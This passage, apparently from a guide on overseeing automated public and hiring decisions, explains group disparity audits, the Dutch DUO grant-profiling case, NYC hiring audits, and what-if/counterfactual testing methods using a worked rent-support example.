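Group rates can stay the same while some individuals get worse results. If the city revises its formula and Q's approval rate stays at 45 percent, perhaps nobody's result changed, or perhaps 20 people gained support and 20 others lost it. Averaging what-if results over a group can hide individual harms in the same way.

The people harmed may also have no logged characteristic in common. If 30 of last year's refused applicants had fled violence at home, and they came from both groups in proportion, comparing P and Q would not reveal them. An analyst would have to search the caseworkers' notes to find them.

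Ferrara adds that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals. He proposes dividing each score among its inputs, then training a second model to predict people's group from that breakdown. If its predictions beat chance, the inputs contribute differently to the groups' scores. That is a useful reason to investigate, but the check is a demanding test of fairness, since the rent formula would fail it if P's applicants had simply lived longer at their addresses.

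### A student-grant profile in the Netherlands

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a score to help decide whom to investigate for a false address. According to Holstege and colleagues, a simple rule gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff then worked down the list for each region and chose by hand whom to check.

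Ethnicity was not an input, and DUO held no individual data on it. Journalists reported that the checks fell mostly on students with a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) recounts that the evidence for this at first rested on surnames and assessments. The national statistics office then counted students by origin at each step of the process. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld counts for very small groups, so the auditors could compare groups without learning any student's origin.

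Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the results. The main ones come from 2014, when about 248,650 students received the grant. The table compares students of non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin:

| What happened to the student | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| The profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
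| Staff selected the student for a check, among those rated high risk | 5.5 |
| Staff selected the student for a check, among those rated low risk | 1.8 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

Measuring each step separately revealed the larger disparity that arose when people made the selection. An audit of the profile alone would have found only the factor of two. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials caused that disparity. The work instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student houses from visits, but the investigation did not cover the causes.

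Students of non-European background also made up a large share of those DUO found to be misusing the grant. Algorithm Audit attributes this largely to excessive checking, which it calls a magnifying-glass effect. A defender of the system could point out that these students were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse, which seems to imply that visits to this group found misuse more often.

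The data can't settle that argument. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased, and DUO's random sample of students was too small to measure misuse independently of the selection process. Some findings of misuse were also wrong. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four court cases over reclaimed grants. Objections to DUO's decisions succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. This is mild evidence that DUO treated objections alike, but it covers only students who objected, 79 to 85 percent of whom had a non-European background.

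Holstege and colleagues later tested whether software could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their tool starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the high-risk ratings vary most. On the 2014 data, after leaving out students for whom the profile had made no prediction, it produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with non-European background |
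|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students and students living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool separated the students whom the profile treated worst. But it grouped students by the same three inputs the profile used to calculate its scores, so it was almost certain to find clusters with very different ratings. The description of the third cluster is the useful part, because an overseer might recognise it as a proxy for migration background, though only the national statistics could confirm this.

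The audit measured who was rated high risk, but not which of those ratings were wrong. Outcomes were known for just 3,179 students whom DUO had reviewed, compared with 298,882 grant recipients in the two years that Holstege and colleagues studied. Selection rates were a reasonable choice for studying indirect discrimination, because being investigated burdens even students who have done nothing wrong. However, the rates don't show whether the selection criteria were justified. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based the criteria on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

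By the time the government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation, the minister had withdrawn the profile and told DUO to check students at random. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission has since advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services. The 2014 figures suggest that removing the score but keeping manual selection would not have been enough. Random checks replace both, and if DUO carries out enough of them, they also produce the unbiased data on misuse that it lacked.

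Other agencies have not measured this. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, which investigated welfare fraud systems in five European countries, that the city had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### Deciding some cases without the system

Even a complete log of decisions made with a system can't show what people would have decided without it. Comparing this year with the year before the system was introduced is unreliable, because the applicants, staff and rules may have changed too.

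Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose *prospective benchmarking*. When an agency adopts an AI tool, it sets aside a random sample of cases for people to decide in the conventional way. These cases resemble the rest apart from chance variation, so differences between the two groups in approval rates, errors or time spent reflect the tool.

The US Social Security Administration used a weaker method than random assignment to evaluate software that grouped similar disability claims. It compared branches that had volunteered to use the software with branches that had refused. If the volunteering branches made fewer errors, the reason might be the software or more committed managers. Assigning cases at random rules out the second explanation.

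Benchmark cases can also show when a model has become outdated. A government can use them as a standard for judging a supplier's system when it can't inspect how the system works. They also keep staff in practice at deciding cases themselves.

Engstrom and Ho acknowledge several difficulties. Staff who have used a tool for years may look only for the kinds of problems it flags, so their unaided decisions would resemble its output and make it seem better than it is. They suggest including people who learned the job before the tool arrived. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might also work unusually hard on the benchmark cases, while those who like the tool might put in less effort than usual. Reviewing in teams would make such manipulation harder. Applicants in the benchmark set also lose any benefit the tool brings.

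Sample size is an obstacle, especially when measuring gaps. If the rent office set aside a random 100 of its 1,000 yearly applications, it could roughly estimate how long applications take. But for the gap between P and Q, 100 cases give an interval from −5 to 35 points, which is too wide to show whether the formula makes the gap better or worse. The city would have to set aside far more cases or combine several years. Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases an agency needs and how often it should repeat the comparison.

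The benchmark is also human judgement, which may be biased. In the Dutch case, the disparity grew when people took over from the score. If caseworkers without the formula approve the same share of each group as caseworkers with it, the formula didn't create the gap, but both sets of decisions may be wrong. A careful second review of cases from each set would help the city find out. Benchmarking still seems worth the effort for a public agency that is just starting to use a system, since it gets much harder once nobody remembers how to decide cases without the tool.

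### New York's hiring audits

New York City made a form of aggregate review compulsory for employers with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers and employment agencies may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

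An independent auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of them, and then the impact ratios. For tools that give a score, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of a selection rate. Suppose a tool scores 200 men and 100 women, and 110 of the men and 40 of the women score above the median for all 300. The rates are 55 percent for men and 40 percent for women, so the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 55, or 0.73. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which avoids some of the noise from tiny groups but leaves their treatment unexamined.

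An auditor can do these calculations without knowing who would have done the job well, but the audit therefore can't show whether the tool rejects good candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the name "disparate impact audit" because the law covers only one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups. The law doesn't cover bias based on age or disability. Its core obligations, as listed in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), don't include a minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.73 and go on using the tool.

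Consumer Reports' *New Research* raises the problem that employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose managers treat the score as one consideration among several may conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, isn't covered by it or doesn't use such a tool.

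The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

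DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a company that performs these audits, gives a similar account. Both firms gain if employers worry about enforcement, so their forecasts of a crackdown deserve some caution, though the figures come from the Comptroller. The 17 problems are potential violations of the law, not cases of biased hiring.

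The difference between 1 and 17 suggests that a published table of ratios is of little use unless someone competent reads it. According to DLA Piper, the department agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These would let officials see how much weight a hiring manager gives the score.

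## How a what-if test works

A caseworker who has reviewed the refused rent-support application may also want to know what would have changed the answer. A what-if test finds out by experiment:

1. Take a recorded case, x.
2. Change one or more inputs and leave the rest alone. This gives an edited case, x′.
3. Run the same system on x′, with the same version and threshold.
4. Compare the new result, f(x′), with the recorded one, f(x).

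The refused applicant had 2 years at the address, no permanent contract and 1 missed payment. The city approves applications that score 60 or more.

| Change | Calculation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 + 4 + 0 − 5 | 49 | Refused |
| A permanent contract | 50 + 4 + 10 − 5 | 59 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 50 + 4 + 0 − 0 | 54 | Refused |
| A contract and no missed payment | 50 + 4 + 10 − 0 | 64 | Approved |
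| Eight years at the address | 50 + 16 + 0 − 5 | 61 | Approved |

A tool should show both the score and the outcome. The contract adds 10 points, but the applicant is still refused, whereas one more year at the address would be enough to change a refusal to an approval for someone on 58 points. An overseer who sees only outcomes would not notice that the contract brings this applicant within a point of approval.

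Changing either the contract or the missed payment alone doesn't reverse the refusal, but changing both does. Somebody who changes one input at a time might therefore conclude that neither matters. Three inputs give only seven combinations to try, but 20 inputs give 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, even if each input has just one alternative value.

The rent formula adds up points, so a caseworker could predict the combined effect of both changes by adding 10 and 5. In many models, the effects of separate changes can't be added this way. Suppose the city changes its formula so that the contract's 10 points count only for applicants with no missed payments. For the refused applicant, a contract alone now adds nothing, a clean payment record alone adds 5 points, and the two together add 15. A caseworker who tested only one change at a time would see no benefit from the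 contract.

### Changing inputs by hand

The simplest tool lets a person type a new value and run the system again. Google AI's *The What-If Tool* (2018) announced a free program that lets people do this without writing code. Until then, testers often had to write a separate program for each model, which made it hard for non-programmers to take part.

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates the program of the same name on US census data, using a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, changing the capital gain (the profit from selling assets) from $3,411 to $20,000 raised the model's score for a high income from 0.336 to 0.991, which changed the prediction from under $50,000 to at least $50,000. The program only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs, so it can test many kinds of model.

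Editing by hand suits a caseworker with a particular doubt about a file. The ledger in the rent case shows that the applicant paid on time, so the test with no missed payment also gives the corrected score, 54. But people test only the changes they think of, so a caseworker who has never considered years at the address a problem won't edit that field.

Google's team first intended the program for journalists, activists and civil society groups. But a user needed a trained model and a dataset to start it, and Wexler and colleagues report that the actual audience was more technical, such as data scientists, product managers and computer science students. A deployer could remove that obstacle by connecting an editing screen to its own system and decision log, so that caseworkers could open a file and start changing values.

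The What-If Tool has changed little in recent years. RepositoryStats, which tracks software projects, lists a version from October 2021 as the latest release. A May 2025 entry in another index, Ecosyste.ms, gives September 2024 as the date of the last code update and does not mark the project as archived. TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still provides instructions online, but a deployer considering the tool should first check that it runs on current software.

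### Sweeping one input over its range

In a sweep, software runs the same case many times, changing one input in steps and keeping the others fixed. For the refused applicant, a sweep over years at the address gives these scores:

| Years at address | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 45 | 49 | 53 | 57 | 59 | 61 | 65 | 65 |

The decision changes between 7 and 8 years, and the score stops rising at 10 because the formula counts no more than 10 years. Varying only the number of missed payments raises the score to at most 54, so even a perfect payment record would not have been enough by itself.

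Sweeps can also correct a wrong impression from a single edit. The census example seemed to show that a larger capital gain makes the model predict a higher income. When Wexler and colleagues swept the whole range, they found that the neural network predicted a lower income for a small gain than for no gain, and a high income for a large gain. By default, the tool tries 10 evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. Capital gains ran up to $100,000, so the values would be about $11,000 apart and could miss a narrow dip. Users can set a smaller range to look more closely.

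The tool helped a researcher at a large technology company find a software fault affecting a model already in use. The researcher expected a certain input to have a strong effect, but varying it across a range of values left the output unchanged in every case tried. The fault, which had gone unnoticed for some time, kept the input from reaching the model in live use.

An overseer doesn't need to understand the model to ask why something the application form requires has no effect. But a flat line for one applicant doesn't prove a fault. Under the changed rent formula, the contract has no effect for anyone with a missed payment but a large effect for everyone else, so the overseer should repeat the sweep on several different cases.

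Software can also apply the same change to every case at once. *Augmenting Decision Making via Interactive What-If Analysis* (Gathani, Hulsebos and colleagues, 2021) describes SystemD, which lets managers do this with business forecasts. In one example, a user adds 40 percent to the number of marketing emails each potential customer opened, and the predicted share who sign a deal rises by 1.35 percentage points, to 43.24 percent.

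The rent office's analyst could use the same approach to estimate how much harm the clerk who enters late payments as missed might have done. Without checking any ledgers, the analyst would remove one missed payment from every refused file that has any and count how many decisions change. If only a handful change, one wrong entry per file can't have caused many wrongful refusals. If hundreds change, the office urgently needs to check the ledgers.

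### Searching for the nearest flip

An overseer can also start from the outcome and have software look for the smallest change that would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote this search as a formula:

> arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the score of the edited case and y′ is the target score, which would be 60 for the rent office. The first part of the formula grows as the edited case's score gets further from the target. The second part, d, measures how much the case has changed. The number λ sets how heavily a missed target counts. The software finds the edited case with the lowest total, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. An office that only needs an approval could accept any score above 60.

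For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs after dividing each by a measure of how much that input usually varies:

> d(x, x′) = sum over inputs k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD stands for *median absolute deviation*. To calculate it for years at the address, the software finds the median number of years among all applicants, then each applicant's distance from that median, and then the median of those distances. If applicants differ widely in how long they have lived at their address, an extra year counts as a small change. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, and such answers are easier to explain in a letter.

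Suppose the MAD is 2 for years at the address and 1 for missed payments. The contract is a yes-or-no input. If more than half of the applicants give the same answer, its MAD is zero and the formula can't divide by it, so the city has to choose a number instead. The table shows every way to get this applicant approved without changing more than necessary, first counting a change in the contract input as a distance of 1 and then as a distance of 3.

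| Change | New score | Distance if a contract counts as 1 | Distance if a contract counts as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract and 1 more year | 61 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A contract and no missed payment | 64 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 more years and no missed payment | 60 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 more years | 61 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With the lower number, the smallest change that would reverse the decision is a contract and one more year at the address, a combination not tried in the manual tests. With the higher number, it is three more years at the address and a clean payment record. The rent rules don't define how large a change a contract is, so whoever sets that number also decides which explanation the applicant gets.

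The rent office could test every possible case, since 11 values for years, 2 for the contract and 5 for missed payments make 110 combinations. Larger models have far too many combinations to test. Wachter and colleagues use the kind of software that trains neural networks. It calculates how the score responds to tiny changes in each input, then adjusts the inputs in the most promising direction. An overseer who can only submit cases and read the results would need a slower search by trial and error.

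The faster search can stop at a change that is smaller than similar ones but not the smallest of all, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest also offering people some of the other results, because a single explanation might rest on something the person can't change.

The researchers' own example shows that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce unrealistic results. A neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, the search looked for changes that would lead to an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, it gave race values such as 0.3, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for Black. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

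With the MAD distance, the search left the grade averages unchanged. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two Black students it also changed their race to white. According to one resulting explanation, the student would have had an average prediction if their exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 "and you were 'white'". This shows that the model used race, but it does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination.

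### Limiting what the search may change

Constraints keep a search from proposing impossible cases. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 is one example. In a second example, on diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues also kept every input within the range found in the training data. A rule that age cannot fall works in one direction only:

> age in x′ ≥ age in x

Other rules can hold an input fixed, such as place of birth, or link two inputs. For example, a person's years at an address can't exceed their age. The user may know limits that the data doesn't contain. In SystemD, Gathani and colleagues let the user set the lowest and highest acceptable value of each input before the search begins.

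The right constraints depend on what the overseer wants to know. To advise the refused applicant, the search should not change missed payments, because the applicant can't go back and pay last year's rent on time. To look for mistakes in the file, the search should be able to change them. Wachter and colleagues consider this an important use of counterfactual explanations, because a person who learns which facts mattered can check whether they were right.

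The age rule can cause the same problem. It makes sense in a letter of advice, but if a bank's model refuses a 60-year-old and would approve the same person at 40, a search with this rule will never reveal this. An overseer's tool should therefore let the user see which constraints are active and switch them off.

Another way to avoid impossible cases is to find the most similar real person who had a different outcome. In the What-If Tool, Wexler and colleagues measure similarity by dividing each numerical difference by the standard deviation, another measure of how much an input varies. For the person with a capital gain of $3,411, the most similar person with a high predicted income was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had no capital gain. A real case is certain to be possible, but it may differ in more ways than an invented one. It also contains someone else's personal data, so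 it is better shown to an overseer than included in a letter.

### Changing only a protected characteristic

To test whether a system uses sex or ethnicity directly, the tester changes that input, keeps all the others the same and checks whether the result changes. This test can't reveal anything about the rent formula, which has no such input and so will return the same score every time.

If the tester suspects an indirect effect, they have to change proxies instead, and someone must decide which inputs count as proxies and what values to give them. In the rent formula, years at the current address could be a proxy for ethnicity. Suppose applicants from the group with the higher approval rate have typically lived at their address for 8 years. Giving the refused applicant 8 years instead of 2 raises the score from 49 to 61 and changes the refusal to an approval.

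The city might reply that a long stay at one address shows a stable tenancy and is a legitimate reason to award points. If the tester accepts this and removes the input from the list of proxies, the same test on the same applicant finds nothing. Software can't settle that disagreement, so a report of the results should list the inputs the tester changed and the reasons for choosing them.

### Paired tests on text

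When a language model reads a CV or a letter, the applicant's sex or ethnicity may appear only in the wording. In a paired test, the tester gives the model two copies of the document that differ in the name, the pronouns or both, and compares the decisions. Google PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* can generate altered versions of a text and helps users check whether a model behaves consistently when, for example, the gender of the pronouns changes.

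Changing only the name on a CV can leave it contradicting itself. The original name may also appear in the email address, a referee may have written "she was always punctual", or the CV may mention a women's football team. Names also suggest more than sex or ethnicity, since some are more common among older people or members of one religion. Testers therefore need several names for each group. With a single pair of names, they can't tell whether the model responded to ethnicity or to something else about the name.

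Suppose an employer tests its screening model on 200 CVs, each with a man's name and then with a woman's:

| Result | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Invited under both names | 110 |
| Rejected under both names | 76 |
| Invited only under the man's name | 12 |
| Invited only under the woman's name | 2 |

The model invites 61 percent of the CVs with a man's name and 56 percent of those with a woman's. If these results came from 200 men and 200 different women, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in ten. But the two CVs in each pair list identical qualifications, so the tester can look only at the 14 CVs where the name changed the decision. If a woman's name were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3 percent of the time.

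The same table can show a problem that doesn't appear in the invitation rates. If the 14 CVs had split 7 to 7, both names would have the same rate, but 14 people's results would still have depended on the name. Before drawing that conclusion, the employer would have to rule out random variation, because a language model can give different answers to the same CV.

### Testing every hiring decision

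In August 2026, the independent researcher Jay Barach published a method for running a what-if test on every decision a hiring system makes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* divides the inputs into merit features, such as education, and protected characteristics with their proxies. For each protected characteristic, the tool gives the applicant the value of the favoured group, meaning the group with the higher rate of favourable decisions. It leaves the merit features unchanged and scores the applicant again. The difference between the scores is the *shift*:

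> Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x₀)

Here s is the system's score and x₀ is the applicant's case after the reset. A negative shift means that the protected inputs lowered the score. The tool then flags the decision if the reset changes the outcome. With τ as the threshold:

> flag(x) = 1 if exactly one of s(x) and s(x₀) is at least τ, and 0 otherwise

If the rent office treats years at the address as a proxy and resets it to 8, the refused applicant's shift is 49 − 61 = −12 points, and the tool flags the refusal. Checking all 1,000 of last year's applications would take 2,000 queries, at two per decision.

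Barach had no access to commercial hiring software and tested the method on two simple models trained on public data. One used Adult, a census dataset, and treated an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant. The other used COMPAS, an American criminal justice dataset, and treated a low risk rating as the favourable decision. Both models received protected characteristics as direct inputs, which a careful employer would avoid. The Adult model advanced women at about 8 percent of the rate for men, an impact ratio of 0.078.

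The reset flipped 8.0 percent of the Adult model's 14,653 test decisions. Only 0.90 percent of all decisions, or about 130, changed from refusal to approval, and Barach calls these *harmed* decisions. The other flips went from approval to refusal, which is surprising for a test that is meant to give everyone the favoured group's values. Age may be part of the reason, because the paper counts people over 40 as disadvantaged, though they may well earn more than younger people in income data. Anyone using such a flag should check which way each decision flipped.

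Barach then tested how well different signals predict which decisions flip. The measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen flipped decision above a randomly chosen unflipped one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5.

| Signal, on the Adult data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness of the score to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
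| Share of the score's explanation that comes from protected inputs | 0.265 |

The last signal, which came from an earlier version of the method, did worse than chance because it ignores the threshold. Protected inputs can make up much of the explanation for an applicant who would be refused anyway, while a small effect from them is enough to change the result for someone near the threshold.

A compliance officer with little time could start with the decisions with the largest shifts. Reviewing the top 5 percent finds 55 percent of the harmed decisions, compared with 6 percent when choosing files by group membership or at random. In this dataset, that would be about 70 people instead of 8, for the same 730 or so files. The advantage shrinks as the officer reviews more files. Finding half of the harmed decisions takes 1 percent of the files, but finding 80 percent takes 34 percent, compared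 with 57 percent when choosing by group.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the what-if test also determines which decisions count as biased. Barach counts a decision as biased if the reset flips it, then ranks decisions by the size of the change that the same reset causes. A high score therefore shows that large shifts and flips tend to go together, but not that the tool finds decisions that a court, or a reviewer who had read the whole file, would independently call unfair.

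The officer could do better without any ranking by reading only the refusals that flip, which make up 0.9 percent of decisions and include every applicant who counts as harmed under Barach's definition. It is still unknown how many of those refusals a careful reviewer would overturn, and how many unfair refusals the test missed because nobody had listed the relevant proxy.

Overseers should treat the tool's explanations as a rough guide. One applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the reset, a shift of about 38 points. The explanation attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, a total of only 21.5. The figures don't match because the explanation comes from a simpler, linear model fitted to the system's scores. The shift comes from the real system, so overseers should rely on that figure.

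Barach also tried correcting the decisions automatically by giving every flagged applicant the outcome from the reset. The impact ratios rose but stayed below the four-fifths line:

| Dataset and characteristic | Impact ratio before | Impact ratio after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.078 | 0.449 |
| Adult, race | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.645 | 0.703 |

The remaining gap comes from the merit features. In the Adult data, education and working hours are correlated with sex and race, and the reset doesn't change them. Barach concludes that flagged decisions should go to a person and that the deployer should examine the merit features more closely. For the rent office, that would mean asking whether permanent contracts are as easy to get for one group as for another, and whether they should be worth 10 points.

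### Decisions that a solver can re-run

What-if tests can also check whether a system's stated reasons are the real ones. If a letter says the city refused an applicant for lack of a permanent contract, a reviewer can add the contract and run the system again. For the refused rent applicant, the new score is 59 and the refusal stands, so the letter omitted at least one other reason.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this check to language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. The researchers took cases in which a model had turned a patient down, edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the model again. The best of the systems they tested reversed its decision in 65.0 percent of the valid cases, and the worst in 26.6 percent. Most of the systems ran on GPT-4.1, an older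 model, but one that ran on GPT-5 reversed its decision in only 59.5 percent.

Editing a medical record without contradicting another part of it is hard. A second language model screened the edits, and a clinician checked a sample and found about 80 percent valid. Some of the unchanged decisions may therefore reflect a faulty edit rather than a faulty reason. Even so, asking a model directly which changes would make the patient eligible raised one system's rate only from 48.9 to 57.7 percent.

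The same paper presents VERDICT, a system in which a *solver* makes the final decision instead of the language model. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The language model translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into formal conditions for the solver. It marks each value as observed in the record, filled in under a stated policy for missing information, or unresolved. The reviewer can see every assumption, change one and run the solver again.

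VERDICT also uses a solver to find the smallest set of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision, which the paper calls *pivotal conditions*. This is another search for the nearest flip, with distance measured by the number of conditions changed. For the rent office, it would choose eight years at the address, because that is the only route to approval that changes one condition instead of two. The MAD distance ranked this change last when a contract counted as 1 and second when it counted as 3. Changing fewer conditions makes the explanation shorter, but the tenant would have to wait six more years to meet this one.

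Changing the pivotal conditions always reverses VERDICT's decision if the change is made to the formal version of the case. A solver also treats identical formal cases identically, which makes what-if results easier to interpret. Ordinary language-model systems that were given an explicit policy for missing information reached the decision it required in at most 81 percent of cases. If a system applies its rules that unevenly, a different answer on the second run may have little to do with the input the tester changed.

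The guarantee doesn't cover the translation into formal conditions. If the language model misreads a record, the solver will reach a wrong decision even though its logic is sound. On a benchmark of 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT running on GPT-5-mini disagreed with the reference answers 59 times. The researchers traced 10 of those disagreements to translation errors and 31 to differences in how VERDICT and the benchmark handled missing information. The patient records were synthetic, and real hospital files contain more gaps and contradictions.

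This approach should suit a benefits office fairly well, because its eligibility rules are already written down. A reviewer could compare each formal condition with the rule it came from and catch a bad translation before it affected hundreds of applicants. The approach is much less useful for rating job interviews, where nobody has written down a rule for a solver to apply.

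## What a what-if result does and does not prove

After running a what-if test, an overseer has to put the result into words, and it is easy to claim more than the test showed. Three inferences are especially tempting:

- Changing the protected characteristic flips the outcome, so the decision depended on it.
- Changing it makes no difference, so there is no discrimination.
- This change flips the outcome, so it would have got the applicant approved.

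### "The outcome flipped, so the decision depended on it"

The rent formula has no input for ethnicity, so suppose an older version did and deducted 4 points from applicants in group Q. One applicant from Q had 3 years at the address, a permanent contract and 1 missed payment. The score was 50 + 6 + 10 − 5 − 4 = 57, a refusal. When the overseer changes Q to P, the score rises to 61, an approval. The argument then runs:

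1. The system refused the case as recorded.
2. The same version, with the same threshold, approves the case when only the recorded group is different.
3. The system always gives the same answer to the same inputs.
4. So, given this applicant's other inputs, the outcome depended on the recorded group.

This argument is valid, and its premises are easy to check when the system is a formula. But it supports a narrower conclusion than most people would draw.

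A what-if result concerns the system's output, which may not be the whole decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) covers only fully automated decisions, because a person with the final say can misuse a good recommendation or make up for a bad one. If the caseworker refused this tenant over a forged document, the 4 points affected the score but perhaps not the refusal.

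A what-if result also concerns only one applicant. The older formula takes 4 points from everyone in Q, but someone who still scores 70 after the deduction gets support either way, so the test produces no flip. A more complicated model might penalise membership of Q for this applicant and reward it for others. Huang and Grote therefore treat a flip as grounds for one person to contest a decision, not as proof that the system disadvantages the group.

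Protected characteristics can also affect a decision only in combination, as the contract and the missed payment did for the refused rent applicant. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a rejected job applicant who is neither white nor a man would still be rejected if only one of those changed, but would get an interview if both did. The overseer therefore has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone.

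A flip also doesn't settle whether the decision was lawful. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) argue in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* that when lawyers ask what happened, they mostly want to know what ought to have happened. A rent office would struggle to justify deducting points for ethnicity, so a flip when ethnicity is changed is strong evidence that its decision was unlawful. Huang and Grote discuss the harder case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected by employers after personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, the test result mattered, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it had little bearing on the job.

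### What it means to change only ethnicity

The what-if test changed a code in a person's record, so it does not prove an overseer's claim about the person, such as "She would have got support if she had belonged to group P."

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) imagine Nora, a Latina woman whose loan application an algorithm refuses, and object to claims such as "Nora would have got the loan if she had not been Latina." To judge that claim, somebody has to decide which facts about Nora stay the same. If she were of another race, she might have grown up in a different district, gone to a different school and earned a different salary.

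The choice depends on what race is, and Kasirzadeh and Smart review three views. If race is a biological trait, changing it alone makes some sense, but they reject this view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position, made up partly of how others treat a person, it hardly makes sense to imagine Nora with a different race and an otherwise identical life.

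Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, had already defended treating race and sex as causes. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, some of which researchers can make. For example, putting different names on identical job applications changes the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what the perception of race is.

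The objection weakens claims about Nora much more than claims about the system. Whether a model responds to an ethnicity code doesn't depend on what race is. An overseer can avoid most of the difficulty by writing "changing the recorded ethnicity from Q to P changes the outcome". Kasirzadeh and Smart also list questions for anyone who wants to go further, including whom the designers consulted about the category, which facts they held fixed and why, and what they lost by reducing race to a variable.

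### "Nothing changed, so there is no discrimination"

Nationality is not an input to the rent formula. A supplier could change it in every file, show that all the scores stay the same, and conclude that the city treats recent migrants fairly. The conclusion relies on two premises that the supplier has left unstated:

1. Changing nationality changes no score.
2. Nationality can affect a score only through a nationality field.
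3. Nothing outside the formula, such as data entry or overrides, treats applicants differently by nationality.
4. So the city does not discriminate by nationality.

Suppose recent migrants have lived at their current address for 3 years on average, and everyone else for 8. As long as nobody exceeds the formula's 10-year limit, migrants lose an average of 10 points, as much as a permanent contract is worth. Take two applicants with these averages, no permanent contract and no missed payments:

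| Applicant | Years at address | Score | Score after changing nationality | Outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent migrant | 3 | 56 | 56 | Refused |
| Other applicant | 8 | 66 | 66 | Approved |

So nationality can affect the score even if the formula has no nationality field. Every formula without that field passes this test, so the test can't help an overseer tell a fair one from a rigged one. For example, if an official who wanted to keep migrants out gave 20 points to anyone with at least 5 years at an address and none to anyone else, changing a person's recorded nationality would still not change their score.

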